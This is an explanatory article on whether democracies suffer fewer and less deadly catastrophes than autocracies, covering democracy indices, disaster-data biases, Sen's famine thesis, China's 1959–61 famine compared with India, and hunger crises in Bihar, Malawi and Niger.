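# Regime type and the frequency and severity of catastrophes

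## Regime types, catastrophes and how the two might be linked

Regime type is the way a country's rulers gain and keep power. Political scientists place it on a scale from autocracy, where a small group decides who rules, to democracy, where voters do, with hybrid regimes in between. Since the economist Amartya Sen argued that democracies with a free press avoid famine, researchers have asked whether something similar holds for earthquakes, floods, industrial and nuclear accidents, and epidemics. Most of the natural disaster studies surveyed in *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters* (Quiroz Flores and Smith, 2012) found fewer deaths where political institutions were better. The reason is harder to identify, because democracies also tend to be richer, be better administered and report deaths more honestly. The question is now also relevant to governments deciding how to handle advanced AI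 systems, whose failures could be rare, unfamiliar and fast, because older catastrophes are the closest precedents they have.

### How democracy gets a number

Two projects supply most of the scores for regime type. The Polity Project, based in the United States, covers every independent country with at least half a million people from 1800 to 2018, when the series ends. Its funder withdrew support in early 2020. The full scale runs from −10, a hereditary monarchy, to +10, a consolidated democracy. Some disaster researchers use only the democracy half, which runs from 0 to 10. It gives a country up to four points for limits on its chief executive, three for open political competition and three for how the executive takes office. It gives no points for civil liberties or for the share of adults who may vote, so South Africa under apartheid scored well.

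The other project, Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), comes from the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. V-Dem typically puts each question about a country and year to five experts. A statistical model then corrects for harsh and lenient raters and produces a best estimate with a margin of uncertainty. V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index goes from 0 to 1 and has five parts: whether voters choose the leaders, who may vote, how free and fair the elections are, freedom of association, and freedom of expression.

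Our World in Data's *The ‘Varieties of Democracy’ data* reproduces the formula, which averages the product of the five parts with a weighted sum in which elected leaders and voting rights count for an eighth each and the other three parts for a quarter each. Suppose every adult in a country can vote and every leader is elected (1 and 1), but the elections are crooked (0.3) and parties and newspapers work under threat (0.4 each). The product is 0.048 and the weighted sum is 0.525, so the country scores 0.29. Including the product lowers the score because a vote is worth little without a real opposition to vote for.

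Both scores omit much that matters in a disaster, including whether officials are competent. Polity's coders look only at central government. V-Dem's electoral index omits the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive, which V-Dem includes in a separate Liberal Democracy Index. The electoral index does include press freedom, so a researcher who finds fewer deaths at higher scores cannot tell whether voting or press freedom explains the difference. McMann and Tisch (2021), in *Democratic Regimes and Epidemic Deaths*, avoid this problem by testing the components of democracy separately.

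Scores also change, sometimes quickly. V-Dem reported that the liberal democracy score of the United States fell by 24 percent in 2025 and that the country dropped from 20th to 51st place. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of that year.

### Frequency and severity

Frequency is how often catastrophes of a given kind begin in a country, and severity is how many people each one kills. A country can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, two countries might lie on opposite banks of a river. One builds no embankments and floods every five years, with 40 deaths each time, or 400 in half a century. The other builds high embankments and has no floods for decades. People settle on the low ground behind the embankments, and officials who notice cracks keep quiet. Then an embankment fails, and the country's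 only flood in that half century drowns 8,000 people, 200 times as many as each of its neighbor's ten floods.

Governments can make reactor accidents less frequent through good regulation, but they cannot prevent earthquakes. However, disaster databases include an earthquake only if it harms enough people, so a country whose buildings withstand earthquakes will appear to have fewer disasters as well as milder ones.

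### Four channels

The simplest reason to expect a link is that rulers want to stay in power. Selectorate theory builds on this idea by distinguishing the selectorate, everyone from whom a leader could draw support, from the winning coalition, the people whose support the leader needs. In a democracy, the selectorate is nearly all adults and the winning coalition is a large share of voters. In a military junta, both may be a small group of officers. A leader with $100 million to spend and 100 essential backers can give each of them $1 million. With 10 million backers, the same money comes to $10 each, and a flood-warning system that protects all of them wins more loyalty. Leaders with large coalitions therefore tend to favor public goods like this, which also protect people outside the coalition.

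Quiroz Flores and Smith tested whether leaders suffer politically when disasters kill people. In democracies and other systems with large coalitions, a disaster as such had little effect on protests or the leader's survival in office, but a high death toll brought more protest and an earlier exit. For autocrats, the death toll made little difference, but the disaster itself was dangerous because it can bring angry people together in camps and weaken the forces that would normally suppress them. An autocrat in that position therefore has more reason to police the survivors than to reduce the death toll.

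This is evidence about motives, which fit the theory only roughly. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels found that voters punish governments for droughts and even shark attacks. Elected leaders also favor their own supporters. In one study of Florida hurricanes that Quiroz Flores and Smith cite, storm intensity explained only about 49 percent of the variation in relief, and political alignment and turnout explained much of the rest.

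Regime type can also affect catastrophes through the flow of information. Rulers need to hear about trouble early, which is unlikely where subordinates suffer for reporting it. The public needs to hear about failures before it can punish anyone for them. Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess found that Indian state governments respond better to disasters where people have more access to news and elections hold governments more accountable. McMann and Tisch expect no net benefit from open debate in an epidemic, because people can use free speech and free association both to press the government to do its job and to organize against its health measures.

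They expect more from checks on bad decisions. A legislature that can question and investigate ministers, or a court whose rulings the executive obeys, can force a slow government to act. Either can also stop a ruinous policy partway through, which matters most in catastrophes that build up over months. Together with elections and the press, these checks make up accountability, the ability to punish rulers for failure.

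All of this concerns what rulers want to do, but whether they can do it depends on state capacity, meaning a government's ability to carry out its decisions through competent officials, revenue and enforced rules. An elected government may want cyclone shelters but have nobody to build them. According to *Gimme Shelter*, a study of disaster preparedness, democratic institutions alone are not enough to protect people.

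State capacity also complicates estimates of democracy's effect on death tolls. If democracy improves the administration over time, capacity is part of how democracy saves lives, and controlling for it will understate democracy's effect. If capable administrations came first and made both stable democracy and low death tolls possible, ignoring capacity will overstate the effect. Researchers can rarely tell from cross-country data which came first.

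### The case for autocracy

When COVID-19 spread, some journalists and public intellectuals argued that authoritarian governments had the advantage because they could respond quickly, control what the public heard and impose measures by force. Another argument is that authoritarian rulers can plan further ahead. A ruler who expects to stay in office for twenty more years can fund defenses that take fifteen years to show benefits, while an elected leader has to fund them before the next election and a successor may get the credit.

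Democratic constitutions also typically give executives emergency powers, as McMann and Tisch note, which weakens the argument that autocracies can act faster. A ruler's long time horizon helps the public only if the ruler has a reason to invest in the public's future welfare, and selectorate theory predicts that a leader with a small coalition will not have one. Autocrats who fear an imminent coup also have short horizons.

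The power to compel is the hardest autocratic advantage to dismiss. A government that can force everyone out of a valley in a day will sometimes save them all. But compulsion increases the effect of whatever the ruler decides, including mistakes. If that is right, outcomes should vary more among autocracies than among democracies, with some excellent responses and some terrible ones, and a study that estimates only average deaths could miss the difference.

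### Three obstacles to a fair comparison

Rich countries tend to be democratic, and wealth saves lives under any government by paying for sturdier houses, better roads and more hospitals. Income is therefore a confounder, a third factor that affects both regime type and deaths and can create a false link between them. V-Dem's world average for liberal democracy peaked at 0.39 in 2003 when Nord and colleagues weighted countries by population, and at 0.60 in 2000 when they weighted them by economic output. The higher figure reflects the larger share of the world's output that came from more democratic countries. To separate the effects of regime type from those of income, researchers can compare countries of similar income, or the same country before and after a change of regime. However, rich autocracies are scarce, so comparisons at the top of the income range rely on a few cases.

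A different difficulty is that closed regimes hide deaths. Most cross-country studies take their figures from EM-DAT, the international disaster database, which a research center at the University of Louvain in Belgium has kept since 1988. Under EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria*, an event qualifies if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- ten or more people dead or missing;
- 100 or more people affected, injured or homeless;
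- a call for international assistance or a declaration of emergency.

Secondary criteria let in some older events that lack figures, such as the worst disaster a region has known.

EM-DAT's staff work from other people's reports. *EM-DAT*, by Delforge, Wathelet and colleagues, lists the sources behind the entries for 2000 to 2023. The news agency Agence France-Presse contributed to 9,366 of them, and official national reports to only 402. Using news reports offers some protection against false official figures, though reporters at a disaster often depend on officials for the toll. In Development's *Disaster Data’s Shaky Foundations Undermine Relief* warns that a government can keep an event out of the database by admitting to only nine deaths. In practice, the government would also have to keep the reported number of people affected low and refrain from asking for help.

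Uneven reporting can make an open country look more disaster-prone than a closed one with the same history, and it can bias estimates of severity in either direction, depending on what the closed government hides. Suppose two countries each have twenty floods that kill 15 people and two that kill 1,000. Journalists in the open country cover all 22. In the closed country, fifteen of the small floods go unreported abroad, so the database shows seven disasters, and the open country seems to suffer about three times as many. Deaths per recorded disaster, however, average about 105 in the open country and 296 in the closed one. If the closed government also reports only half the deaths from its two large floods, its average drops to 154 and its total to less than half the open country's.

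Uneven reporting also distorts trends over time. Recorded disasters rose from about 100 a year in the 1970s to about 400 a year in the past two decades, and Our World in Data's *Is the number of natural disasters increasing?* attributes at least part of the rise to better reporting of small events. EM-DAT's *Known Issues and Limitations* strongly recommends excluding pre-2000 data from trend analyses. This is a problem for research on regime type, which needs long periods to observe countries changing regime; McMann and Tisch's data, for example, start in 1900. Reporting also varies by region. Seven countries, five of them rich democracies, account for 32 percent of the 275 heat waves in EM-DAT between 2000 and 2024, while heat waves in sub-Saharan Africa often go unrecorded.

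Democracies undercount disaster deaths too. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, the government reported 64 deaths, counting only people the storm killed directly. A study it commissioned later put the toll at 2,975, based on excess mortality, the number of deaths above the level expected from earlier years. Regimes differ more in how easily outsiders can challenge the first figure. After the 2008 Sichuan earthquake in China, which officially left about 70,000 dead and 18,000 missing, parents and journalists who investigated why schools had collapsed faced censorship, surveillance and detention, according to In Development. Yet Chinese authorities do revise tolls upward. Disaster specialists Srikanth and Petley cite Typhoon Maysak in July 2026, whose official toll rose from 39 to 159 in six weeks. The COVID-19 pandemic had already allowed a much broader comparison of official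 counts with excess mortality.

Even if every government reported its losses accurately, regimes would still be hard to compare because losses from catastrophes are often heavy-tailed, meaning that a few huge events account for much of the total. The 2005 Kashmir earthquake killed at least 87,350 people in Pakistan, about as many as 8,700 disasters that only just meet EM-DAT's threshold of ten deaths. An average can therefore depend on whether one event falls inside the study period, and thirty years without a major disaster are little evidence of how a regime would handle the worst case. Excluding the outliers makes the statistics more stable but discards the catastrophes people most want to understand.

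The tail of the distribution of death tolls is heavier or lighter depending on which catastrophes one counts. In EM-DAT's records, low-mortality events together kill more people than high-mortality ones, which is evidence against the idea that the largest events cause most deaths. But according to EM-DAT's documentation, the database misses deaths from drought and covers epidemics poorly, and hunger and disease caused the largest death tolls of the past century.

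## The Chinese famine of 1959–61 and India since independence

The deadliest famine on record struck China between 1959 and 1961 and killed at least 15 million people. India, which was also poor, rural and populous, has had no comparable famine since independence in 1947. Amartya Sen based much of his argument about democracy and famine on this contrast.

### Sen's thesis

Sen's work on famine began with economics. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), he argued that people can starve while food is available if they lose their entitlements, his term for their means of obtaining food, such as wages. He turned to politics the following year in a lecture comparing India and China, and he and the economist Jean Drèze developed the argument in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989). Sen gave a well-known version in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), writing that "no substantial famine has ever occurred"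 in an independent, democratic country with a "relatively free press".

The word "independent" in Sen's claim excludes famines under foreign rule, in which he includes those of British India and Ireland. China governed itself during its famine, and Sen uses it to show that self-government is not enough, according to a book extract in ThePrint. For a country to count as "democratic", he requires free discussion and uncensored news as well as majority rule. The word "substantial" allows for smaller famines but sets no threshold.

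Sen worded the claim more loosely in *Development as Freedom*, also from 1999, saying that no famine had ever occurred in a "functioning democracy" and citing Zimbabwe as one example. Daniel (2005), in the Crooked Timber blog post *Sen on famines and democracy*, objected that Zimbabwe was then a one-party state under Robert Mugabe. If such a country counts as a democracy while it avoids famine, and any country that has a famine can be dismissed as not functioning, nothing could refute the claim. The essay's wording is easier to test because researchers can check whether a country has competitive elections and critical newspapers before they look at its famines.

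Sen's explanation combines rulers' wish to stay in power with the flow of information. Famine mainly kills the destitute, so a government can usually prevent deaths by offering them paid work, which lets them buy food. To show how little this costs, Daniel supposes that a famine threatens the poorest tenth of a population, whose consumption may be only 3 percent of national output. Restoring half of that consumption would cost 1.5 percent of output, and a government that failed to spend it would give the opposition an easy argument against it. But the people at risk are a small minority, so the threat to the government depends on whether other voters know and care about them.

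Reporters in hungry districts can expose distress that officials are hiding, but they can also raise false alarms. According to Daniel, local media once wrongly convinced Senegal's government that it faced a famine, and the country had to return aid and apologize to donors.

### From inflated harvests to mass starvation

By the late 1950s, the Chinese government had left peasants with few ways to protect themselves from famine. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, describe how it merged farms into collectives, banned private grain stores and stopped peasants from moving away. Each autumn the state took (or "procured") a share of the harvest to feed the cities, pay for imported equipment and build up reserves. Villagers ate the rest in communal kitchens.

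*The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) traces the famine back to a purge in 1957. Mao Zedong, the leader of the Communist Party, had invited criticism of the Party and received far more than he expected. In June the Party responded with the Anti-Rightist Campaign, which branded nearly half a million people as "rightists" before it ended in 1958. Many lost their jobs and went to labor camps. Criticizing grain procurement was one of the main grounds for being branded a rightist, so officials who survived the purge had good reason to keep quiet about problems with procurement.

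In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to raise farm and factory output rapidly. Local officials competed to announce miraculous crop yields, and the Party newspaper, the *People's Daily*, celebrated them in hundreds of articles. As these claims passed up the hierarchy, they inflated the reported national grain harvest by 88 percent in 1958 and 59 percent in 1959. The central government wanted 80 to 90 percent of any surplus, much of which existed only on paper. Between 1957 and 1959, the state increased the amount of grain it took by 40 percent while output fell by 13 percent. When officials could not find enough grain, they accused peasants of hiding it, ransacked homes and withheld rations.

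The leadership could have changed course in July 1959, when Peng Dehuai, the defense minister, expressed concern at a Party meeting in Lushan. Meng and colleagues know of no other senior leader who warned of a possible famine. Mao had Peng dismissed, and the government did not take his reports into account when it procured grain that autumn. Village stores ran out early in 1960, and deaths peaked that spring. The government began to respond systematically only in the summer. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, and China began to import more grain than it exported.

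China exported about 2 percent of its grain output in the late 1950s. Meng and colleagues estimate that the 1959 harvest provided 2,421 calories a day for each person in China, about three times the 804 they calculate people needed to stay alive. By these estimates, 2 percent of the harvest could have kept 6 percent of the population alive, or nearly 40 million people. Stopping exports would have saved far fewer than that unless the government had also sent the grain to the starving villages.

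### Counting the dead

Ó Gráda (2007), in *Making Famine History*, estimated the famine's death toll by fitting a trend to China's death rates from 1950 to 1969. He found 23 extra deaths per thousand people over the three famine years combined, or about 15 million in a population of 650 million. Meng and colleagues cite other researchers' estimates of 16.5 million, 30 million and 45 million. Ó Gráda considers the evidence for claims of 50 or 60 million very flimsy.

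The estimates are sensitive to the normal death rate each researcher assumes. Lowering that rate by one death per thousand people a year raises the estimate by 650,000 famine deaths a year, or about two million over three years. These totals exclude the tens of millions of births that the famine prevented or delayed.

Even 15 million deaths would almost certainly make this the largest famine in history, though it may not have been China's worst in proportion to population. A famine in 1877–78 killed 9.5–13 million people when the country had about half as many inhabitants, a larger share than Ó Gráda's figure implies for 1959–61.

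### Why villages lost too much grain

Meng and colleagues show that a poor harvest followed by heavy procurement is not enough to explain the deaths. After the state had taken its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had about 2,329 calories a day for each rural inhabitant, more than the 1,871 they estimate people needed for heavy labor and healthy child development. Some places must therefore have had far less food than others.

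To find out which, they compared death rates with grain output per person in 19 provinces. They distrusted official harvest figures from the Great Leap, so they estimated harvests from the weather, the land and the size of the rural population, using the relationship between these and output in other years. In normal times, death rates did not vary with grain output per person, but during the famine they were higher in provinces that grew more grain per person.

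Meng and colleagues attribute this odd result to how the state set its quotas. It tried to take everything above what a region needed for food and seed, so it took a larger share from productive regions. It also fixed the quotas in advance. Officials often needed more than a year to verify a harvest, so in practice they based quotas on output from two or more years earlier.

Suppose each person needs 200 kilograms of grain a year. The state expects a harvest of 400 kilograms per person in a fertile region and sets a quota of 200. It expects 240 in a poorer region and sets a quota of 40. Then both harvests fall by a quarter, to 300 and 180. After procurement, people in the fertile region go hungrier despite having grown more food, because they have 100 kilograms each while people in the poorer region have 140.

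They estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32 to 43 percent of the famine's deaths. It has as much to do with central planning and weak state capacity as with autocracy. About seven men in Beijing made almost all procurement decisions, using reports that passed slowly through several layers of government, and the 1957 purge had removed many of the statisticians. An elected government that collected grain the same way could also have taken too much in the first bad autumn, but it would have struggled to ignore the consequences through the following winter if newspapers had been free to report them.

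Another explanation is the ambition of provincial leaders. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) compared provinces run by full members of the Party's Central Committee with provinces run by alternate members, who ranked lower and had more to gain from promotion. Excess procurement was about 3 percent higher under the alternates, which corresponded to about 1.1 more deaths per thousand people. Kung and Chen concluded that political rank alone could explain 16.83 percent of the excess death rate.

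That figure now deserves little weight. In an expression of concern about *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2023), the American Political Science Review warned that the paper may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) had already compared full and alternate members who ranked close to the line between the two groups, and found a gap in procurement three times as large as the average gap between all full and all alternate members. Officials may well have starved their provinces to advance their careers, but nobody has a dependable estimate of how many deaths this caused.

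He and Wu offer better evidence about fear. They collected the number of purge victims in 1,389 counties from local histories and compared how grain extraction and death rates changed once the Great Leap began. Before the purge, counties with more victims had followed similar trends to those with fewer. Afterwards, officials in the counties with more victims exaggerated harvests more and took more grain. The predicted death rate in a famine year was 26 per thousand in a lightly purged county (55 victims) and 28 per thousand in a heavily purged one (226).

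That is a small difference, and it fits with Meng and colleagues' finding that measures of provinces' political zeal, including the size of the 1957 purge, explained much less of the variation in deaths than grain productivity did. But comparisons between places cannot detect the effect of a fear that all officials shared. Officials in counties with few victims knew what had happened elsewhere, and after Lushan the whole Party knew what had happened to Peng.

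Ó Gráda gives more weight to poverty and the weather. Grain output peaked in 1958, then fell to 15 percent below that level in 1959 and 28 percent below it in 1960. Tree rings from Huashan, in central China, suggest that April to July of 1960 was among the driest there since 1600. Across 24 provinces, economic output per person before the famine and the share of the crop lost during it together account for about two-fifths of the variation in excess mortality, and poorer provinces suffered more.

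This is hard to reconcile with the finding that provinces rich in grain suffered more, although a province could grow plenty of grain and still be poor. The samples also differ, because the 19 provinces in the main analysis by Meng and colleagues exclude Sichuan, which together with Anhui accounted for nearly half of all deaths in Ó Gráda's data. Ó Gráda nonetheless faults the leadership, which he thinks could have saved millions of lives by admitting the disaster and appealing for foreign aid.

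### India's record

Famines continued in India until near the end of British rule, the last in Bengal in 1943. Sen writes that they then "disappeared suddenly" with the arrival of multiparty democracy and a free press. Economists still dispute whether Bengal was short of rice in 1943 or had enough but the poor could not afford it. The dispute does not settle whether Sen is right about democracy, because Bengal was then under British rule.

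The change at independence was less abrupt than Sen suggests. Ó Gráda writes that British relief policy became less harsh after the famines of the 1890s, and cites research that found Bengal's mortality fluctuated less after 1900 because of better weather and stronger safety nets. Sen says India survived the drought of 1973 without a famine, but Ó Gráda cites an estimate of 130,000 famine deaths in Maharashtra in 1972–73 and calls the case a marginal exception to Sen's rule. Critics also point to Bihar, the subject of *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen 2003).

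India may have been lucky as well. The worst famines in history mostly followed two bad harvests in a row, and India as a whole had consecutive drought years only once between 1871 and 2002. Still, 130,000 deaths is less than 1 percent of even the lowest estimate for China. The definition of a "substantial" famine affects how often India has had one but hardly changes the difference in severity.

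In *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (2002), Besley and Burgess tested Sen's mechanisms within India and linked news and elections to better disaster relief. They measured how much food and disaster relief each major state's government provided between 1958 and 1992 when harvests failed or floods damaged crops. They used newspaper circulation to measure access to news. Papers in local languages seemed to matter most, as one would expect if relief improves because news of rural distress reaches voters who can punish a state government for it.

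This design avoids a major problem with comparing India and China, because all the states share a constitution and a national government. However, Besley and Burgess measured how much relief governments provided, and more relief does not always mean fewer deaths. People also buy more newspapers where they are better educated and better organized, and such people may get government help for reasons unrelated to newspapers. The study is good evidence that the press and elections influence relief, but it cannot show that they explain why India has had no famine on China's scale.

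### Deaths outside famines

Drèze and Sen themselves supplied the most uncomfortable fact about India's record. In *Hunger and Public Action*, they compared ordinary death rates in the two countries in the 1980s, which were about 12 per thousand people in India and 7 per thousand in China. They applied the difference to India's 1986 population:

781 million × (12 − 7) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 3.9 million extra deaths a year.

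Over eight years this comes to about 31 million, slightly more than their high estimate of the famine's death toll. At this rate, India would match a toll of 15 million in less than four years and a toll of 45 million in between eleven and twelve years.

The gap reflects decades of decisions about health care, schooling and food distribution, which governments of either kind could have made differently, so the calculation does not show that elections cause deaths. It does show how narrow Sen's thesis is. A famine is sudden and visible, and everyone knows roughly what the government should do about it. A child's death from diarrhea after years of poor nutrition is not news, and no single decision by a minister caused it. Research on Kalahandi, a poor district in the Indian state of Orissa, likewise found that a free press had helped to prevent famine there but had not prevented widespread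 malnutrition and many deaths.

### What two countries can prove

India and China differed in more than elections. China had abolished private farming and banned the grain trade, while India had done neither. Meng and colleagues report that more than 60 percent of the twentieth century's famine deaths occurred in economies without markets, so collectivized agriculture is a serious rival explanation to regime type. The two are difficult to separate, since the governments that imposed collectivization by force did not have to face voters.

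Comparing China before and after 1961 is more informative. The Communist Party has remained in power since then without tolerating opposition parties or a free press, and the country has had no further famine. Meng and colleagues give several reasons for this. Procurement fell from almost 30 percent of output in 1960 to about 10 percent by 1965, China continued to import grain, and the government did not bring back the most extreme policies of the Great Leap. Output per person sometimes dropped by 5 to 10 percent in later years, but never again by 15 percent, as it had in 1959. The system for setting quotas stayed largely the same. A one-party state can therefore avoid famine for decades if its policies are less reckless. Daniel makes a similar point about Kenya, which he says had avoided famine since independence despite being undemocratic for much of that time.

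Mao himself also seems to have been responsible for much of the toll. He welcomed the inflated yield figures because they helped him silence colleagues who opposed the Great Leap. He also cut meetings of the Party's top committee from two a week to six a year. Another leader of the same Party might have listened to Peng and reduced procurement in the autumn of 1959, before most of the deaths.

But the system allowed Mao to ignore Peng, and Sen's argument is strongest here. He stresses that the policies stayed in place for three years while killing millions, because no opposition party or newspaper could challenge them. Elected governments also adopt foolish farm policies, but they are less likely to keep them once people start dying in large numbers. Democracy should therefore reduce the severity of famines even where it does little to prevent the mistakes that start them.

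China's earlier history suggests that state capacity made the danger worse. Between 1900 and 1949, under governments that were mostly weak and never properly democratic, at least four famines killed between 10.5 million and 13.5 million people in total. The famine of 1959–61 alone killed more than that. Mao's government had officials in every village who could seize grain, and it had made sure that they would not report the consequences.

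## Hunger under elected governments: Bihar, Malawi and Niger

A single substantial famine in an independent democracy with a free press would refute Sen's claim. Critics have proposed the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 as counterexamples. In each, people went hungry on a large scale while an elected government did too little or acted too late. Estimates of the deaths vary enormously, and researchers disagree about whether to call these episodes famines.

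### Bihar, 1966–67

Bihar had more than 50 million people and very little irrigation when the rains failed in 1966. Its grain output in 1966–67 was about 48 percent of normal, and in five of its 17 districts it was less than 30 percent. Harvests across India had been poor the year before, so the government had almost no grain in store when the drought began.

Myhrvold-Hanssen argues that Bihar had a famine by Sen's own standards. Sen distinguishes famine from ordinary hunger by a sudden collapse in food consumption that hits some groups far harder than others. Surveys in Bihar found that average intake in several regions dropped from 2,200 calories a day to nearly 1,200, and that in the worst-hit areas in May 1967, farmers with land were eating 1,840 calories a day while laborers were eating only 1,210.

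India's ban on private grain trade between states, a policy called zoning, made food more expensive in Bihar. Officials defended the ban as a way to buy up surplus grain. In August 1967, 100 kilograms of rice cost 288 rupees in Bihar and less than 90 in prosperous Punjab. Traders would normally have carried grain from Punjab to Bihar until the prices moved closer together.

Politics also slowed relief. Under the Famine Codes, rules inherited from British India, officials had to watch for warning signs such as rising prices, declare a famine when enough of them appeared, and offer paid work to everyone who needed it. Conditions in Bihar met the test by late February 1967, the month of a general election, but officials did not declare a famine until April 20, about two months before the monsoon would make relief work difficult. Some relief had begun the previous autumn, but Brass (1986), in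 *The Political Uses of Crisis*, found that governments and agencies accepted the seriousness of the situation only gradually and reluctantly. The approaching election seems to have given officials a reason to avoid the word "famine", although on Sen's theory it should have sped up relief.

The press covered the crisis, but Myhrvold-Hanssen thinks it did so badly. He cites Brass, who described the coverage as a political drama in which politicians knowingly played their parts. Local newspapers accepted the official explanation that drought had left too little food, although the government's own statistics pointed to other causes. Myhrvold-Hanssen suspects that low literacy was partly to blame, since journalists have little reason to write for people who cannot read.

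The drama may still have been useful, since Brass found that politicians used the language of crisis to win help, and help came. In 1967 the government distributed about 2.1 million tonnes of cereals in Bihar, much of it American food aid, up from 0.8 million the year before. By May, more than four million people, mostly children and mothers, were getting a free meal each day. Many writers therefore describe Bihar as a famine averted.

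Whether they are right depends on how many people died. Myhrvold-Hanssen cites an official death rate of 13.9 per thousand in 1967, against a normal rate of about 10, which would mean roughly 200,000 extra deaths in Bihar. But the demographer Tim Dyson, in *Demographic Responses to Famines in South Asia*, considers Bihar's registered death rates "virtually useless", because abrupt changes in the figures for both deaths and population distort them. Infant death rates do not have this problem, though officials missed many infant deaths. Those rates showed no real rise in 1966 or 1967. Dyson concludes that there is little evidence of major excess mortality, but that the data are too weak to rule it out. The government's starvation figures are not useful either, because it at one point admitted to 217 starvation deaths nationwide, then reclassified them as suicides by "voluntary starvation".

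A low death toll would not prove that relief worked well, either. Jean Drèze, Sen's co-author, thought officials directed relief much better in Maharashtra in 1972–73 than in Bihar, and Dyson does not dispute this. Yet Maharashtra is where Dyson finds clear evidence of excess deaths, about 130,000, mostly just after the rains returned. In earlier Indian famines, drought had suppressed malaria, and the next monsoon brought it back to a weakened population. Differences in disease, migration or luck may explain part of the contrast between the two states.

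### Malawi, 2002

Malawi gets more than 60 percent of its calories from maize, and floods in early 2001 cut the maize harvest by around 30 percent. Save the Children reported that maize prices rose 340 percent almost overnight. People sold their animals, picked crops before they were ripe and mixed sawdust into their flour.

In *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, Rubin (2008) used the case to test Sen's claim and found that Malawi's political system mostly met Sen's conditions. The country had held multiparty elections since 1994. Turnout in 1999 was 94 percent, President Bakili Muluzi won re-election with 52 percent of the vote, and international observers judged the election substantially free and fair. Malawi had a varied private press, and Rubin found no sign that the government censored reports of the famine. Muluzi's supporters did beat up journalists, but the quarrel was over his attempt to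 win a third term. However, the state owned the two radio stations that covered 90 percent of the population, and in 2000 about 43 percent of people said they never got news from newspapers.

Malawi's government acknowledged the crisis. In August 2001 the agriculture minister called a meeting of aid donors, warned them of a shortage and asked for food. The following February the vice president described babies dying on their mothers' backs in queues for maize. A former deputy agriculture minister expressed fear that voters would punish the government in 2004 if it handled the crisis badly. Malawi's politicians had the motive to prevent famine that Sen's theory predicts, but very little grain or money with which to do so.

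The grain should have come from a national reserve, which was empty by mid-2001. The agency that ran it owed about $13 million, and the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the European Union urged the government to pay the debt by selling aging maize. They proposed cutting the reserve from 175,000 tons to 60,000, enough for two months, and exporting the difference. Officials exported only 35,000 tons, sold most of the rest at home through dubious deals, and did not restock after a bumper harvest in 2000. A Catholic commission later named prominent people who had bought maize cheaply from the reserve and resold it after the price rose.

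Donors also misjudged the shortage. As late as January 2002, the American-funded Famine Early Warning System reported that Malawi had more than enough food, because it counted large crops of cassava and sweet potatoes. Its cassava figures came from the Ministry of Agriculture, which had promoted the crop with American support and wanted to show results. Cassava prices were rising along with maize prices, which should have raised doubts about those figures. Inflated harvest figures misled people in democratic Malawi as they had in Mao's China, although Malawian officials did not face a purge if they corrected them.

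Meanwhile, donors were withholding the money that Malawi needed to import maize. Aid paid for more than 40 percent of the government's budget. The IMF held back $47 million because of overspending, the European Union suspended $13 million and demanded another $7 million back after an audit, and the United States and Denmark also withdrew funds. Donors wanted to know where the grain reserve had gone before they released more money.

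Rubin's best evidence that aid mattered more than elections comes from 1992, when the autocrat Hastings Banda still ruled Malawi. The maize harvest fell by about 60 percent and the grain reserve was also low, but no famine followed. Malawi imported 347,000 tons of maize in 1992, compared with 10,000 in 2002, and received 234,000 tons of cereals as food aid, compared with 48,000.

Foreign donors do not answer to Malawian voters, so elections gave them no reason to hurry. But the donors were distrustful partly because of corruption, which voters, courts and newspapers are supposed to restrain. The Anti-Corruption Bureau investigated the grain sales and Muluzi replaced the agriculture minister, but only after the maize was gone.

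Estimates of the death toll range from 300 to 85,000, and Stephen Devereux contributed to both the lowest and the highest. He first suggested 1,000 to 3,000 excess deaths, and he and a colleague later estimated 300 to 500. In 2007, he and another colleague estimated 46,000 to 85,000 hunger-related deaths by scaling up local surveys, one of which recorded 122 such deaths among 19,752 people. The 2007 estimate measures something different from excess deaths, because it includes some people whose neighbors blamed their deaths on hunger but who would have died that year anyway.

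United Nations agencies surveyed 5,055 people and found about 1.9 deaths per 10,000 people a day, nearly twice the rate that aid agencies use to define a disaster. Rubin calculates that this meant about 250 more deaths among them than normal in a year. But the surveyors had deliberately picked the worst-hit communities in ten badly affected districts. Applying their result to all 5.6 million people in those districts would give about 275,000 excess deaths, more than three times the highest published estimate Rubin cites. He concludes that the true number was in the thousands, a reasonable estimate but one based on thin data.

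### Niger, 2005

Niger's crisis had more to do with prices than with a lack of food. The price of millet doubled between March and August 2005, but Cornia and Deotti (2013) conclude in *Millet Prices, Public Policy and Child Malnutrition* that the poor harvest of late 2004 explains little of what happened. They put more weight on badly functioning grain markets in Niger and neighboring countries, and on mistakes in food policy, relief and health funding.

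Rubin, in *The Niger Famine*, also blames unfavorable terms of trade, meaning that people could get little food for what they had to sell. When this happens, a family can starve even if the local market has plenty of food. Suppose a herder's goat normally buys 100 kilograms of millet. If the price of millet doubles, the goat buys 50 kilograms. If the price of goats also halves because other desperate herders are selling, it buys only 25.

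According to Ó Gráda, the Famine Early Warning System had listed Niger as needing urgent attention before the end of 2004, and the government had an emergency plan. The World Food Programme, the United Nations' food aid agency, raised the alarm in March 2005 but failed to attract donors. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières followed in April. Food began to arrive in large quantities only in August, after foreign media had covered the story in July. *Ordeal in Niger; A New Face of Hunger, Without the Old Excuses* (Polgreen 2005) described the pictures that a BBC correspondent had sent around the world, including one of a father weeping for the son he had just buried.

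President Mamadou Tandja consistently denied there was a famine. Rubin recounts that he told BBC reporters "the people of Niger look well-fed". Sen expected press reports to influence governments through voters. In Niger, the reports that changed the response reached television audiences abroad, who could put pressure on aid agencies but could not vote Tandja out. He evidently did not think that ignoring the hunger would harm him more than admitting to it.

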